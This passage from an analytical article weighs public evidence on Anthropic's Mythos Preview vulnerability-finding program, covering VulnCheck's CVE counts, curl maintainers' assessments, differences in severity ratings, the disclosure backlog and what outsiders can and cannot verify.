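Garrity's case rests on the gap between the launch publicity and the visible results. In April, VulnCheck found 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers, of which only one was explicitly credited to Project Glasswing. By November, it had linked 442 to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 CVEs published by then in 2026. Attackers were known to have used only two of the 442.

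These figures are useful, but they are weak evidence that Mythos Preview is less dangerous than Anthropic claims. They leave out every flaw that is still secret. One would also expect few attacks if private reporting let maintainers patch the flaws before attackers learned of them.

VulnCheck sells data about software vulnerabilities, so it benefits when people doubt a rival source of such data. Its articles on Anthropic also advertise its products. Garrity's counts are still credible, because he takes them from public pages and they largely add up. His interpretations need more caution, as his reading of the duplicates shows.

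Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, dealt with the reports directly. Curl is a free program for transferring data that a great deal of other software uses. Mythos Preview's first examination of curl produced five findings, of which one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. By November, Stenberg had received 45 more reports. VulnCheck says that of the 34 published so far, curl's developers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine.

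Curl's maintainers judged only six of the 25 reports they had assessed, or 24%, to be vulnerabilities. Anthropic's dashboard gives a rate of 94.2%. Both can be right, because Anthropic's rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts a bug as real even if the maintainer does not plan to fix it, for example because it falls outside the project's security rules. Curl's developers were asking whether they had a security problem to fix. Curl is also a single project that many people have already examined, so it may not be typical.

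The same difference affects severity ratings. Claude and the outside firms gave the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. Among findings in the September ledger that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude cannot see. That is reasonable, but it also means that a maintainer's rating is often a better guide to what a flaw means for that project's users. Anthropic's April claim of thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws relied on the model's ratings.

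### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not respond to Poireault's request for comment before his article came out, but it had already given its explanation in the May update and on the dashboard. Outside firms, of which there are only six, must reproduce each finding, judge its severity and write a report. Many maintainers are volunteers who already receive large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

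In May, the company gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Much of the 90-day window remained, and the company was probably overlooking some patches that maintainers had released without an advisory. It also said that its own reports were adding to the load on an overworked community, an unusually frank admission for a company promoting a product.

This explanation accounts convincingly for slow reporting and patching, but Anthropic also controls how fast it adds to the backlog. Between 22 May and 2 November, its models produced 14,947 more candidates, while total reports rose by only 3,491. Garrity estimated in June that clearing the backlog would take about 2.4 years at the pace of the first 60 days. Anthropic has since moved some of the checking to maintainers who volunteer for it. This may be the only way to keep up, but it gives more work to the group that Anthropic describes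 as overloaded.

A shortage of reviewers is a much weaker excuse for publishing late. By the time a deadline passes, Anthropic has already sent the maintainer a report, so it does not have to start the analysis from scratch. It may have to remove some details or confirm that a patch exists, but it can meanwhile state how many entries are overdue without any maintainer's help.

### Where the public record runs out

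The ledger and dashboard give outsiders much more than developers usually provide, and let them catch mistakes they would have missed in an ordinary progress report. Garrity could compare Anthropic's patch count with its list of fixed findings, and readers could check his interpretation against Anthropic's definitions. For a revealed flaw, anyone can also check the hash, the old source code and the maintainer's advisory.

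Outsiders still cannot examine most of the individual findings. On 2 November, Anthropic counted 230 CVE records for findings in its ledger but listed fewer than 100 of them. The others belonged to findings still within their disclosure window or were not yet public. Without the date of each report, outsiders also cannot tell which findings are overdue.

The public record has the least detail about the partners' work, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing. In May, Anthropic wrote that most of its roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, but it gave detailed numbers for only a few partners. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, which readers can compare with Mozilla's own security notices. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better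 than that of human testers. Outsiders can't check Cloudflare's claims in a similar way because the bugs were in its own systems.

The later total is even harder to assess. Partners had found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity flaws by May, and CNA later reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities for April through July. The second figure covers a longer period and may include less serious flaws and findings from partners who joined in June, so comparing the two does not show how quickly the work was progressing. Neither figure shows how many of the flaws have patches. Anthropic's ledger covers only its own scanning of open-source software, so outsiders have no hashes or deadlines for the flaws its partners found in their own products.
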